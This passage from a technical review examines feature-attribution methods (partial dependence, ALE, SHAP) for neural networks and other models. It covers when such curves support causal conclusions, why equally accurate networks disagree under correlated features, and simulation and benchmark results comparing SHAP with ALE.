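The left side is the average target if someone set X₁ to x₁ in the real world. The integral averages the expected target over the usual distribution of the other features, X₂. A network trained to minimise squared error estimates this expected target, and replacing it with the network's prediction turns the right side into PD(x₁). For the result to be a causal effect:

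- The network must be accurate, including at the combinations of features that the curve averages over. Those combinations must also be possible, which rules out many correlated features.
- None of the other features may be an effect of X₁.
- The other features must block every *back-door path*, a chain of causal links that connects X₁ to the target and begins with an arrow into X₁. Most such paths pass through a common cause.

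In the humidity example, adding sunlight as an input to the network blocks the path through the weather system, and the slope of the PD curve changes from −2 to the correct −1. The example with s and n violates the second condition, because the noise recorded in x₂ is also a cause of x₁. The slope of −1 for x₂ is therefore not a causal effect, even though the network predicts perfectly.

Adding features can also make things worse. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, as x₁ is of s and n. Two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. If x₁ is 3, for example, anyone who learns that n is 2 also knows that s is 1. A researcher who gives a network every available variable may therefore open new back-door paths while closing others.

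Zhao and Hastie apply the conditions to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these features block all back-door paths. PD curves from three machine-learning models suggest that prices are insensitive to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or some confounder remains, and they call their causal assumptions subjective judgments.

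In the same data, houses farther from Boston's employment centres tend to cost more. But when Zhao and Hastie hold the other features fixed, the random forest predicts higher prices close to the centres. They suggest that buyers will pay more to be near the centres if everything else is equal, but that distance raises prices indirectly through mediators such as lower crime. The total effect of distance on price is positive and the direct effect is negative. A scientist who compares a network's curve with a physical law needs to know which kind of effect the law describes.

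For ALE, Zhao derives a different set of conditions. If a feature can only be 0 or 1, ALE takes the cases in which it is 0, switches it to 1, and averages the change in the prediction. This is the formula for a natural direct effect, and for a continuous feature ALE adds up many small effects of this kind. Reading the curve as an effect in the real world mainly requires that there be no confounding between:

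- the feature and the other features
- the feature and the target
- the other features and the target

The last two conditions hold automatically if the "target" is the network's own output. The first condition may still fail, because it concerns how the features arise in the world. It fails in the humidity example, where weather systems affect both humidity and sunlight. ALE still gives the correct slope of −1 if the network includes sunlight, because the relationship is additive. If there were interactions, ALE would not be guaranteed to give the correct answer.

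Zhao and Hastie conclude that PD plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Whether models can support scientific explanations

Freiesleben and colleagues think that a trained model can support inferences about the world, as long as the question is about associations. They advise researchers to state the question mathematically and check whether the best possible predictor could answer it. If it could, researchers should choose a method that would give the right answer for that predictor, apply it to the trained model, and estimate the uncertainty. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this most useful when the features are easy to measure and the target is not. For learning about the world, they reject methods that feed the model unrealistic combinations of features and recommend M plots and conditional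 Shapley values.

Conditional SHAP, however, is one of the methods that credit suppressors. The apparent conflict with Haufe and colleagues comes from two meanings of "association". Haufe and colleagues ask whether a feature is related to the target by itself, and x₂ is not. Freiesleben and colleagues also allow questions about what a feature adds when others are known, and x₂ adds a great deal once x₁ is known. Both questions can be worth asking, but their answers do not describe a mechanism.

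Freiesleben and colleagues allow causal conclusions in a few situations. One is when the features are causally independent of each other and all cause the target. Another is when the back-door conditions hold. A third is when the training data include real interventions and the training method favours relationships that stay stable under them.

Buijsman adopts a stricter account, on which a scientific explanation has to identify causes and what would have happened if things had been different. He argues that machine learning can meet this standard when researchers build the models for causal inference. *Double machine learning*, for example, uses one model to predict the feature of interest from the confounders and another to predict the target from them. It then subtracts each prediction from the actual value and compares what is left over. In the humidity example, expected humidity falls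 by half a unit for each extra unit of sunlight, so the leftover humidity is humidity plus half the sunlight. The leftover evaporation is exactly the negative of this, which gives the correct slope of −1.

The method still depends on someone measuring sunlight and knowing that it is a confounder. Algorithms can try to learn the causal diagram from data, but Buijsman reports that they make many mistakes. In one test, an algorithm found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. It also included one false arrow in 95 of the runs.

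Buijsman expects less from ordinary predictive networks. Researchers can sometimes extract a small set of equations that reproduces a network's behaviour. One team did this for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, when it judged whether a price fell within a given range. Equations with at most two intermediate variables matched the model in 85% of test cases. But equations extracted from the pneumonia model would still show asthma lowering the risk of death, and equations from a climate network that violates conservation of energy would violate it too. Buijsman therefore treats extracted equations as candidate explanations, to be tested by intervening in the world.

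Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more optimistic. They argue that explanations combined with causal reasoning can extract mechanisms from networks that outperform human models, which they call "learning from the learners". Their best example is the control of turbulent drag. SHAP identified the most important structures in a flow, and researchers trained a controller by rewarding it for reducing them. This worked better than rewarding it for reducing drag directly.

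This is stronger evidence than a SHAP map that resembles a known flow pattern, because the controller acted on the flow. But the evidence for a mechanism comes from the controller's success, while SHAP suggested what to target. Fluid dynamics is also a favourable field for this approach, because a simulation can supply the complete state of the flow, making hidden confounders unlikely.

Vinuesa and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation, and they regard stability under intervention as the key test of whether a model has captured a mechanism. They also propose a separate causal analysis. Since analyzing a full flow field would take too much computation, they would use a network to compress the flow into a few variables, run the causal analysis on those, and then use SHAP to link them to physical regions. In that last step SHAP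 is still explaining a network, so its usual limits apply. Their statement that SHAP can identify "causal importance in the physical flow domain" therefore claims more than the method alone can support.

Haufe and colleagues argue that inferring a mechanism from an explanation requires knowing how the data arose, which a more transparent model would not reveal. Even in a model as simple as x₁ − x₂, the weights do not show whether x₂ is noise or an outflow. Haufe and colleagues also doubt that expert judgment can replace this knowledge. Experts may reject a correct explanation because the pattern is new to them, or come to believe that a suppressor is informative because explanations keep highlighting it. Gambhir and colleagues, writing as physicists, agree that connecting a model's behaviour to physical principles or causes requires information from outside the model.

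These objections apply to attributions used on their own. They do not rule out the approach in the drag experiment, where researchers tested a hypothesis by acting on the flow. Someone with only weather records cannot run such a test and has to take the causal assumptions from existing physics. If those assumptions already include the relationship the network is supposed to have learned, finding it in a SHAP plot adds little evidence for it.

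## Experiments that retrain networks on correlated features

The correct attributions are unknown for field data, but researchers who write the function that generates their data know them and can compare SHAP values with this *ground truth attribution*. By training many networks on such data, they can measure how far the explanations are from the ground truth and from each other. When features are correlated, the explanations can differ widely even among networks that predict equally well.

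### Why equally good networks disagree

The *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, is the set of models that predict about equally well but use the features differently. If two features are always equal, the set is unbounded and includes the earlier models x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂, which make identical predictions. If the correlation is imperfect, the set is bounded, and a linear example shows how its size depends on the correlation.

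Let the target be x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is r. A model with weights 1 + d and 1 − d is wrong by d(x₁ − x₂), so its mean squared error is 2d²(1 − r). Suppose that an error of up to 0.02 is too small to matter. The weights can then vary this much:

| Correlation | Largest d | Possible weights on x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.68 to 1.32 |
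| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 to 2 |

At a correlation of 0.99, a model that ignores x₁ and doubles x₂ is good enough. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive the same pattern for linear models: the width of the set of good-enough models grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − r). The amount of data needed to estimate the difference between the two weights grows even faster, because with n data points and noise of variance σ², the estimate has a variance of at least 2σ²/(n(1 − r)). At a correlation of 0.99, reaching the same precision therefore takes 100 times as much data as it does for independent features.

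SHAP values can disagree with the ground truth because SHAP describes the network inaccurately, or because the network has learned a function other than the true one. For example, at the point (1, 1), marginal SHAP values of 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂ correctly describe the model 2x₂ but not the target. Comparing SHAP values with the ground truth measures both errors together, so separating them requires further tests.

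### A benchmark with known attributions

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a benchmark that resembles a climate prediction problem. Each input is a map of sea-surface temperature anomalies (departures from the normal temperature for the time of year). The map has 458 grid cells, each with its own piecewise linear function with five break points. Neighbouring cells have similar functions. The target is the sum of all 458 function values, so a cell's correct attribution, relative to a map with zero anomalies, is the value of its function.

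With that all-zero map as the reference row, exact marginal SHAP would give these same attributions for the true function. Conditional SHAP would divide the attribution among correlated cells, so it would score badly by design. The benchmark is also easier than many real problems because the target has no interactions.

Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million maps with the same correlations between cells as real ocean observations. They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of them, and it explained just over 99% of the target's variance on the rest, compared with 65% for a linear regression. They tested eight explanation methods, not including SHAP. The best methods produced attribution maps whose average correlation with the ground truth was about 0.8. One of these methods, Input × Gradient, multiplies each cell's value by the network's local slope for that cell. The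 slopes alone had almost no correlation with the ground truth, because they measure how sensitive the output is to each cell, not how much the cell contributes to it.

A benchmark of this kind can only test an explanation method if the network is nearly a copy of the true function. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) is a follow-up on convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in images. It treats the ground truth as a fair standard only for a network that predicts almost perfectly. But even a network that explains 99% of the variance can differ from the true function in how it uses correlated cells. If explanations have an average correlation of 0.8 with the ground truth, the mismatch could therefore come from the methods, the network or both.

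### What 360 networks showed

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) set out to break that condition in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. From a map with 460 ocean cells, they created nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations. Each version keeps the pattern of the observed correlations but moves all of them closer to 1. By the paper's formula, two cells that are uncorrelated in the observations have a correlation of 0.10 in the weakest version, 0.85 in the fifth and 0.94 in the sixth. The correlations in the stronger versions are therefore more extreme than those in real ocean data.

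For each version, Krell and colleagues trained ten networks on each of four sample sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000), for 360 networks in total. The ten networks differed only in their random starting weights. They then explained 200 maps per network with KernelSHAP and Input × Gradient, and measured the correlation between each attribution map and the ground truth. They also tried LIME, but dropped it because its results barely agreed with the ground truth.

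KernelSHAP needed 10,000 evaluations per map to give stable values. With 1,000 or 5,000, repeated runs on the same network gave different values, which a researcher could easily mistake for a difference between networks. Explaining 200 maps for each of 360 networks at 10,000 evaluations per map takes 720 million evaluations.

With 1,000 training samples, stronger correlations did not lower the average agreement with the ground truth. At first they raised it, probably because maps whose cells resemble each other make the target easier to learn. But the spread of agreement widened, sharply so from the sixth version on. Some explanations matched the truth better than before, while others matched it very poorly. A researcher who trains one network gets only one of these explanations and cannot tell from the map whether it matches the truth well.

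More data raised the average agreement and narrowed the spread. With a million samples, the attributions were close to the truth at every correlation strength. Few observational records are nearly that long. A monthly record covering 150 years contains only 1,800 maps, so a network trained on it is much closer to the 1,000-sample case unless researchers add output from climate simulations.

To find out which error was responsible, Krell and colleagues used two faithfulness tests, which compare an explanation only with the network's behavior. One test sets 50 random cells to zero, 30 times over, and checks whether the prediction changes most when those cells have the largest total attribution. The other changes one cell at a time. If stronger correlations had made SHAP describe the networks less accurately, the scores should have fallen, but they hardly changed. The wider spread therefore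 came mainly from the networks, which had learned different functions.

This is good evidence, but like marginal SHAP, the tests rely on unrealistic inputs, in this case maps that the real ocean would never produce.

As the correlation between features increased, the networks' attributions also spread over more cells, even when the training sets were large. A diffuse SHAP map could therefore reflect correlated inputs rather than a physical influence over a wide area.

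Krell and colleagues also found that disagreement between networks can warn researchers of inaccurate attributions when there is no ground truth. The more closely the ten networks' attributions for a map agreed, the closer they were to the truth, and the relationship was roughly linear. This makes sense if each network's attributions equal the truth plus an independent random error. In that case, if each network's attributions had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, any two networks' attributions would have a correlation of about 0.81 with each other.

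The check cannot detect an error that all the networks share. For example, networks trained on humidity without sunlight would all show the same doubled slope. The benchmark could not reveal this problem because its networks receive every variable that affects the target.

### Grouping grid cells

Much of the disagreement between networks was over how to split attribution between neighbouring cells. Suppose one network gives two adjacent cells attributions of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. The maps look different, but both networks give the pair a total of 4. Krell and colleagues therefore used four of the ten networks to calculate SHAP values for square patches of cells, called superpixels. Agreement with the truth rose substantially from single cells to two-by-two patches, and it tended to rise most in the strongly correlated data.

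Krell and colleagues calculated the patch values in two ways, by treating each patch as a single player and by adding up the SHAP values of its cells. The results were nearly identical, which they take as further evidence that correlation had not made SHAP inaccurate. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the two calculations always give the same marginal SHAP values for a function without interactions, whatever the correlations. The true function has no interactions, so the match may only show that the networks had learned few interactions.

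In an earlier study, *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) found that regrouping the inputs can change an explanation completely. They examined FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts fog at an airport on the Texas coast 24 hours ahead. Its input is a stack of 384 maps of variables such as wind, humidity and temperature at different heights and times. Each map has 32 by 32 cells, so the network receives 393,216 values.

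One study explained a single network at three levels of detail: five groups of physically related maps, the 384 separate maps, and patches within each map. Exact SHAP was feasible only for the five groups. For the patches, the researchers adapted PartitionSHAP, which repeatedly splits the input in half and tests each piece only in combination with the larger blocks around it. A user could reach opposite conclusions about which features mattered, depending on the grouping.

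One reason is that FogNet responds to patterns. Changing a single cell, or a single height in a temperature profile, may have little effect when the neighbouring values carry much the same information, but changing the whole profile can have a large effect. Krell and colleagues suggest that if patches matter but single cells do not, the network probably relies on spatial patterns.

Researchers can answer a different question with each grouping, so reporting only one can mislead readers even if the calculation is correct. Trying several groupings and publishing only the one that resembles known physics would be worse. Retraining FogNet once takes more than two hours, so an ablation experiment that retrained it without each input value in turn would take about 90 years of computing.

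### Why no ranking can suit every network

Many studies reduce SHAP values to a ranking of features. Caraker and colleagues prove that a ranking cannot have all three of the following properties when equally good models disagree about the order of two features:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the set, so retraining does not change it.
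- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This is not the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

To prove this, suppose that model A gives j the larger attribution and model B gives it to k. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. If it puts j first and is stable, j also comes first for model B, but a ranking faithful to B would put k first. Putting k first contradicts model A in the same way. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

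The theorem assumes that models disagree about which of two features matters more, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. Caraker and colleagues show that disagreement is inevitable when the two features, j and k, are interchangeable. This requires that swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, that the type of model allows the swap, and that training is random and favours neither feature. Swapping the two inputs' connections in a network that relies more on j produces an equally accurate network that relies more on k. Training is equally likely to produce either network, so chance determines which feature ranks higher.

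Neural networks with standard random starting weights can meet the theorem's conditions on the model and its training. The condition on the data, that the features be interchangeable, is much stricter. Temperature and vapour pressure deficit, for example, are strongly related but not interchangeable, so the theorem does not guarantee that networks will rank them in different orders.

The order of two independent features with equal effects would also depend on chance, because the swapping argument applies equally to them. Zero correlation therefore does not always avoid the problem, although Caraker and colleagues list it as a way to do so. Correlation matters because it allows features with unequal effects to change places. Suppose the true weights in the linear example are 1.5 and 0.5. With the same tolerance for error, the weights can move by only 0.1 when the features are independent,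 so their order cannot change. At a correlation of 0.99 they can move by 1, more than enough to reverse the order.

The theorem also treats small and large disagreements alike. For the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ at the point (1, 1), with a feature correlation of 0.99, the marginal SHAP values are (2, 0) and (0, 2), while the conditional SHAP values are (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01). Both methods rank the features in opposite orders for the two models, but only the marginal SHAP disagreement would be likely to change a scientist's conclusion.

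### How often rankings flip in boosted trees

The numerical bounds in *The Attribution Impossibility* apply to models other than neural networks. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, it removes much of the signal the other could have supplied, so the first feature keeps an advantage. Under idealised assumptions, its attribution is 1/(1 − r²) times the other's, where r is their correlation, or 5.3 times when r is 0.9. In simulations at that correlation, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on their depth.

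For a Lasso, the ratio is infinite, because the features it drops get no credit. For a random forest, which trains its trees independently, it approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues give no such formula for neural networks, where the ratio depends on the architecture and the starting weights.

Their survey of 77 public data sets also used only boosted trees. They trained 20 models per data set with different random seeds and looked at pairs of features whose correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the less common order. Of the 77 data sets, 71 had such correlated pairs and 52 (68%) had at least one unstable pair. The share with an unstable pair was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

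Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. By their calculation, a pair whose true rate is exactly 10% would be flagged only 32% of the time. But a pair with a true rate of 5% would be flagged 7.5% of the time, and a single flagged pair makes a data set count as unstable. In a data set with a hundred such pairs, at least one false alarm is likely. The survey could therefore overstate the problem as well as understate it, especially in data sets with many features.

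Correlation alone did not make rankings unstable. In Lending Club records, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but the ranking within each pair was stable because one feature was clearly more important. It is less certain how different two features must be for their ranking to be stable. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, features whose true weights differed by 0.2 changed order 48% of the time, but in another with the same correlation and difference, they never did.

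### Results for neural networks

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on a breast cancer data set with 569 samples and 30 features that describe cell nuclei, then ranked the features with KernelSHAP. The order was unstable for 380 of the 435 feature pairs (87%), compared with 162 (37%) for boosted trees. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped at a rate of 40% in the neural networks and 48% in the boosted trees.

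To see how much of this variation came from KernelSHAP, they used it to explain a single network 20 times with different background samples. There were 47 unstable pairs with 50 rows per sample and 18 with 200 rows. The order of perimeter and area never changed. As in the sea-surface experiments, most of the variation came from the networks rather than from SHAP.

The 87% figure calls for some caution. It covers all pairs, including weakly correlated features and features that hardly matter, whose order may flip without any consequence. The data set is also small, and small training sets produced the widest spread in the sea-surface experiments. Each random seed also changed which samples went into the training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues kept this split fixed for the boosted trees, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. The changing split probably caused some of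 the instability in the neural networks too.

### Averaging over many networks

A researcher can give up completeness and report some features as tied. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains many models with different seeds and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. It changes only the explanation, not the deployed model or its predictions.

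If the seeds are independent, the variance of the averaged score is the single-model variance divided by the number of models, M. This holds for neural networks as well as for trees. To keep the chance of a wrong order at 5%, the researcher needs about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between two features' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. A gap half as large as σ requires 11 models, while a gap of 0.15σ requires about 120. Interchangeable features have no gap, so no number of models will put them in a meaningful order.

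Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models for unstable pairs, but their results with 25 models vary, and all of them come from boosted trees. The flip rate was below 1% in one simulation, between 3% and 4% in another, and 29.8% for the perimeter and area of the nuclei. For this last pair, it fell to zero with 50 models. That is probably an artefact, because they drew the ensembles from a pool of only 50 models, so every 50-model ensemble was the same. Their theory predicts a flip rate of about 14% for that pair with 50 independent models.

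To decide which features to report as tied, the paper divides the average gap by its standard error and calls the pair unstable if the result is below 1.96. A pair that passes has a reliable order on average, but not necessarily in any single model. By the paper's formula, if a pair only just passes with 25 models, about 35% of single models would rank the two features the other way. For its diagnostic threshold, the paper gives this figure as 2.5%, which does not follow from the formula.

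The main drawback is training time. Training 25 FogNet models would take more than 50 hours, and each would need its own SHAP calculation. Researchers can save time by starting with five models and adding more only for pairs that remain uncertain. Caraker and colleagues estimate that this approach requires about 12 models on average.

An explanation averaged over 25 networks also describes the group rather than the network in use, so it could hide how much that network depends on a faulty instrument. A scientist studying the atmosphere may still prefer the average because it does not depend on one network's starting weights. But the average converges on what the training procedure tends to produce, which can differ from the truth. If only x₁ affects the target and the networks usually split its effect with a correlated x₂, the average will credit both, and adding more networks will make that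 result more stable without correcting it.

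## SHAP and ALE compared on the same models

When features are correlated, marginal SHAP depends partly on a network's predictions far from the data, and ALE mostly does not. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to apply both methods to the same models and put the results on the same scale. They already average SHAP values into one importance score per feature, but ALE produces a curve, so Zhu and Apley devised an ALE score to compare with SHAP's. They also invented ALE plots, so they have a stake in the result.

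### Importance scores from ALE curves

The simplest score, the *main-effect score*, measures how far an ALE curve is from flat by taking the variance of the curve's height over the data. Zhu and Apley report the square root, which has the same units as the prediction. A feature that affects the predictions can still score near zero if its effects cancel on average, because its ALE curve is then nearly flat.

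Their *total-effect score* avoids this by keeping the local effects separate instead of averaging them within each interval. The method joins one local effect from each interval end to end to form a curve, and repeats this until it has used all the data points. It then lines up the curves near the middle of the feature's range and bases the score on the variance across the whole collection.

In the model x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), with independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the local effect of x₁ is 2x₂, which ranges from 0 to 2 and averages 1. The ordinary ALE curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, which gives a main-effect score of 0.29. The separate curves have slopes from 0 to 2, and their total-effect score is 0.33. Zhu and Apley prove that the total score is never smaller than the main one, and that the two are equal only if the feature has no interactions, so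 the difference indicates how strongly a feature interacts with others.

The total score depends on which local effects the method joins. One version joins the smallest effect from each interval into one curve, the second smallest into another, and so on. If the model's predictions are jagged, as a random forest's often are, this collects random errors of the same sign into one curve and inflates the score. A second version joins effects from data points whose other features are similar, so more of the errors cancel. The total scores below all come from the second version.

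### Exact scores for a linear model

For a linear model, every score has a formula, and extrapolation cannot cause errors because the formula holds everywhere. Zhu and Apley use the model b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃. Each feature has a variance of 1, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of r, and x₃ is independent of both. They score SHAP by averaging the squared SHAP values and taking the square root. ALE and marginal SHAP then both give each feature the size of its coefficient, whatever the correlation. Conditional SHAP does not:

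| Model | ALE and marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, with r = 0.9 | 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ | 0.63 for x₁, 0.45 for x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃, with r = −0.9 | 1 for x₁ and x₂, 0.5 for x₃ | 0.24 for x₁ and x₂, 0.5 for x₃ |

Zhu and Apley consider results like these fundamental problems and leave conditional SHAP out of their numerical tests. The second row is less damaging than it looks, though, because in the recorded data x₃ accounts for more of the variation in the predictions than x₁ and x₂ combined. When r is −0.9, x₁ and x₂ nearly cancel, and their sum has a variance of only 0.20, compared with 0.25 for 0.5x₃. The score of 1 measures how much the predictions would vary if x₁ varied and x₂ stayed fixed. Zhu and Apley prefer that measure because someone might later control the two features separately, but they accept that the choice could depend on the application.

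### One hundred networks

Estimated models are a harder test because they can be wrong where there are no data. Zhu and Apley reused the target function from the original ALE tests, x₁ + x₂², where the two features have nearly equal values. They trained 100 neural networks, each on a new noisy sample of 200 points. The two terms have standard deviations of 0.293 and 0.304, so a good method should give the features nearly equal scores.

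| | ALE, main effect | Marginal SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for x₁ (standard deviation) | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.301 (0.067) |
| Average score for x₂ (standard deviation) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.328 (0.132) |
| Average gap between the two scores | 0.051 | 0.127 |
| Scores in the network with the largest gap | 0.202 and 0.379 | 0.689 and 0.005 |

Both methods were close to the truth on average, but a researcher usually has only one network. SHAP's scores varied about two to four times as much as ALE's from network to network, even though all the networks had similar cross-validation accuracy, close to the theoretical limit. Zhu and Apley think extrapolation is the likely cause.

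In the most extreme case, SHAP gave x₂ almost no importance, scoring it 0.005 against 0.689 for x₁. ALE's scores for that network differed by at most 0.177, the largest gap in any of the hundred networks, so the network must have used x₂ near the data. The SHAP score for x₁ is also higher than expected. Exact SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so if x₂ gets almost nothing, x₁ should score about 0.59, the standard deviation of the predictions. Errors in estimating the SHAP values may therefore explain some of the extreme result.

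ALE's worst case, 0.202 and 0.379, is not very good either. ALE reduces the effect of extrapolation on the scores, but they still reflect whatever split between the two features the network has learned.

### A larger test with interactions

The second simulation had 10,000 points and four features. x₁, x₂ and x₃ had equally strong separate effects, x₁ and x₂ also interacted, and x₄ had no effect. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ was 0.9. Zhu and Apley trained a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest, and each explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation. The first two rows below show the scores that the true function would get.

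| Model | Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | ALE, total effect | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
| True function | Marginal SHAP | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Neural network | ALE, total effect | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| Neural network | Marginal SHAP | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Boosted trees | ALE, total effect | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Boosted trees | Marginal SHAP | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
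| Random forest | ALE, total effect | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Random forest | Marginal SHAP | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

For the neural network, both methods correctly ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃. For the random forest, SHAP ranked x₃ first and x₂ third. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on points with independent features, the boosted trees and especially the forest were much less accurate than the network, which probably explains the difference in rankings.

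Another reason SHAP ranked features wrongly is that it splits the interaction between x₁ and x₂ equally, which adds only a quarter of the interaction's variance to each feature's score. ALE's total score includes the whole interaction for both features. For the true function, the gap between x₂ and x₃ is therefore 0.48 with ALE but only 0.14 with SHAP, so a smaller error can reverse SHAP's order. SHAP's errors were also larger. For the forest, its scores for x₂ and x₃ were off by more than 0.2, while ALE's largest error was about 0.08.

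Neural networks may not extrapolate safely. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared PD curves for several kinds of model on simulated data with a correlation of 0.85 between features. They measured how well the sum of each model's curves matched the model's own predictions. Rescaling the curves improved the match by 59% for neural networks but only 3.9% for random forests. They suspect that the networks' predictions away from the data were too large or too small, though they did not test this.

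### Bike rentals and computing costs

Zhu and Apley also returned to the Washington bike data, with a network that predicts the logarithm of hourly rentals from ten features. Both methods ranked the hour of the day first by a wide margin. Whether the day is a working day ranked differently across the scores: fifth by ALE's main-effect score (0.09), second by its total-effect score (0.56) and fourth by SHAP (0.24).

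The second-order ALE plots show why. Predicted rentals peak during the morning and evening rush hours on working days, but not on other days. The type of day therefore has a large effect on the timing of predicted rentals but little effect on their average over all hours. SHAP splits this interaction between the hour and the type of day, whereas the total ALE score counts it in full for both. Nobody knows the correct ranking, and all three rankings are reasonable answers to different questions.

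ALE was much faster, because the SHAP estimator that Zhu and Apley used needs 200 predictions per data point for each feature by default, while ALE needs two. On a laptop, ALE's main-effect score took less than a second per feature and its total-effect score about three seconds, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for SHAP. The difference would be smaller with an estimator designed for neural networks, such as DeepExplainer, or if SHAP explained only a sample of the hours. SHAP's longer run also produces a separate explanation for each hour, which ALE cannot do.

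*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) breaks down the errors in PD and ALE curves and finds that sample size strongly affects these errors, especially for ALE. Short observational records are therefore a problem for ALE as well as for SHAP.

*On the global feature importance for interpretable and trustworthy heat demand forecasting* (2026) uses both methods and describes ALE as much more reliable in general. It also describes ALE as less sensitive to "mutual correlations of the input features, namely their interactions", but correlations and interactions are different properties. ALE is less sensitive to correlations, but interactions can still distort its curves.

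### A test that favours SHAP

Selbæk and Hammer used a different test and reached a different conclusion. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For ALE, they add up the heights of the features' curves at a new data point. For SHAP, they first turn the points in each dependence plot into a curve by averaging the SHAP values within 20 intervals of the feature.

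They applied this to 13 real data sets and four kinds of model, including neural networks. The SHAP curves accounted for 79.8% of the variance in the models' predictions on held-out data, compared with 71.3% for ALE and 70.2% for PD. The difference between SHAP and ALE was statistically significant, but the one between ALE and PD was not. When they used the curves to predict the actual outcomes in the classification tasks, SHAP again did better than ALE, which did worse than a simple linear model.

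SHAP's advantage over ALE shrank when Selbæk and Hammer let a regression rescale each curve before adding it to the others. The scores rose to 82.3% for SHAP and 80.6% for ALE, so most of ALE's deficit seems to have come from the size of its curves rather than their shape. In simulations with independent features, SHAP had no advantage over ALE and was slightly worse than PD.

Averaging SHAP values at each feature value could itself have raised SHAP's score, because the averages can pick up the effects of correlated features. To check, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the models' predictions in the same way, without using SHAP. After rescaling, these curves scored 78.1%, below all three methods, so averaging alone does not explain SHAP's lead.

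The test still cannot show that an individual curve is correct. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model is x₁, the curves x₁/2 and x₂/2 rebuild every prediction perfectly, although the model does not use x₂. The test also seems insensitive to how SHAP divides credit, since marginal SHAP and a version of conditional SHAP for trees had almost identical scores on tree models. The test is useful for measuring how well a set of curves summarises a model's predictions on realistic data, but a scientist comparing one curve with a physical law needs that curve to be correct by itself.

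### A bend that both methods share

One way to check a SHAP or ALE curve is to see whether the other method gives the same result. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares two SHAP estimators with LIME, treats agreement between methods as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the relationship is correct or causal. SHAP and ALE can agree on a curve that most readers would misinterpret, as a simple example shows.

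Suppose a network has learned the function

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

where x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x₂ equals −x₁ plus a little random noise. For any fixed x₂, the prediction is a straight line in x₁ with a slope of 1 + x₂. The network's response to x₁ alone has no curvature anywhere.

The local effect of x₁ is 1 + x₂. Among data points with x₁ = z, x₂ averages −z, so the average local effect is 1 − z. Adding up these effects and centring the result gives

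ALE(x₁) = x₁ − x₁²/2 + 1/6

The slope of this curve falls from 2 at the left end to 0 at the right end.

For marginal SHAP, the average prediction is −1/3, because x₁ and x₂ average zero and their product averages −1/3. With only x₁ known, the expected prediction is x₁, and with only x₂ known it is x₂. Joining first, x₁ adds x₁ + 1/3. Joining second, it adds x₁ + x₁x₂. The SHAP value is the average of the two:

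φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + 1/6

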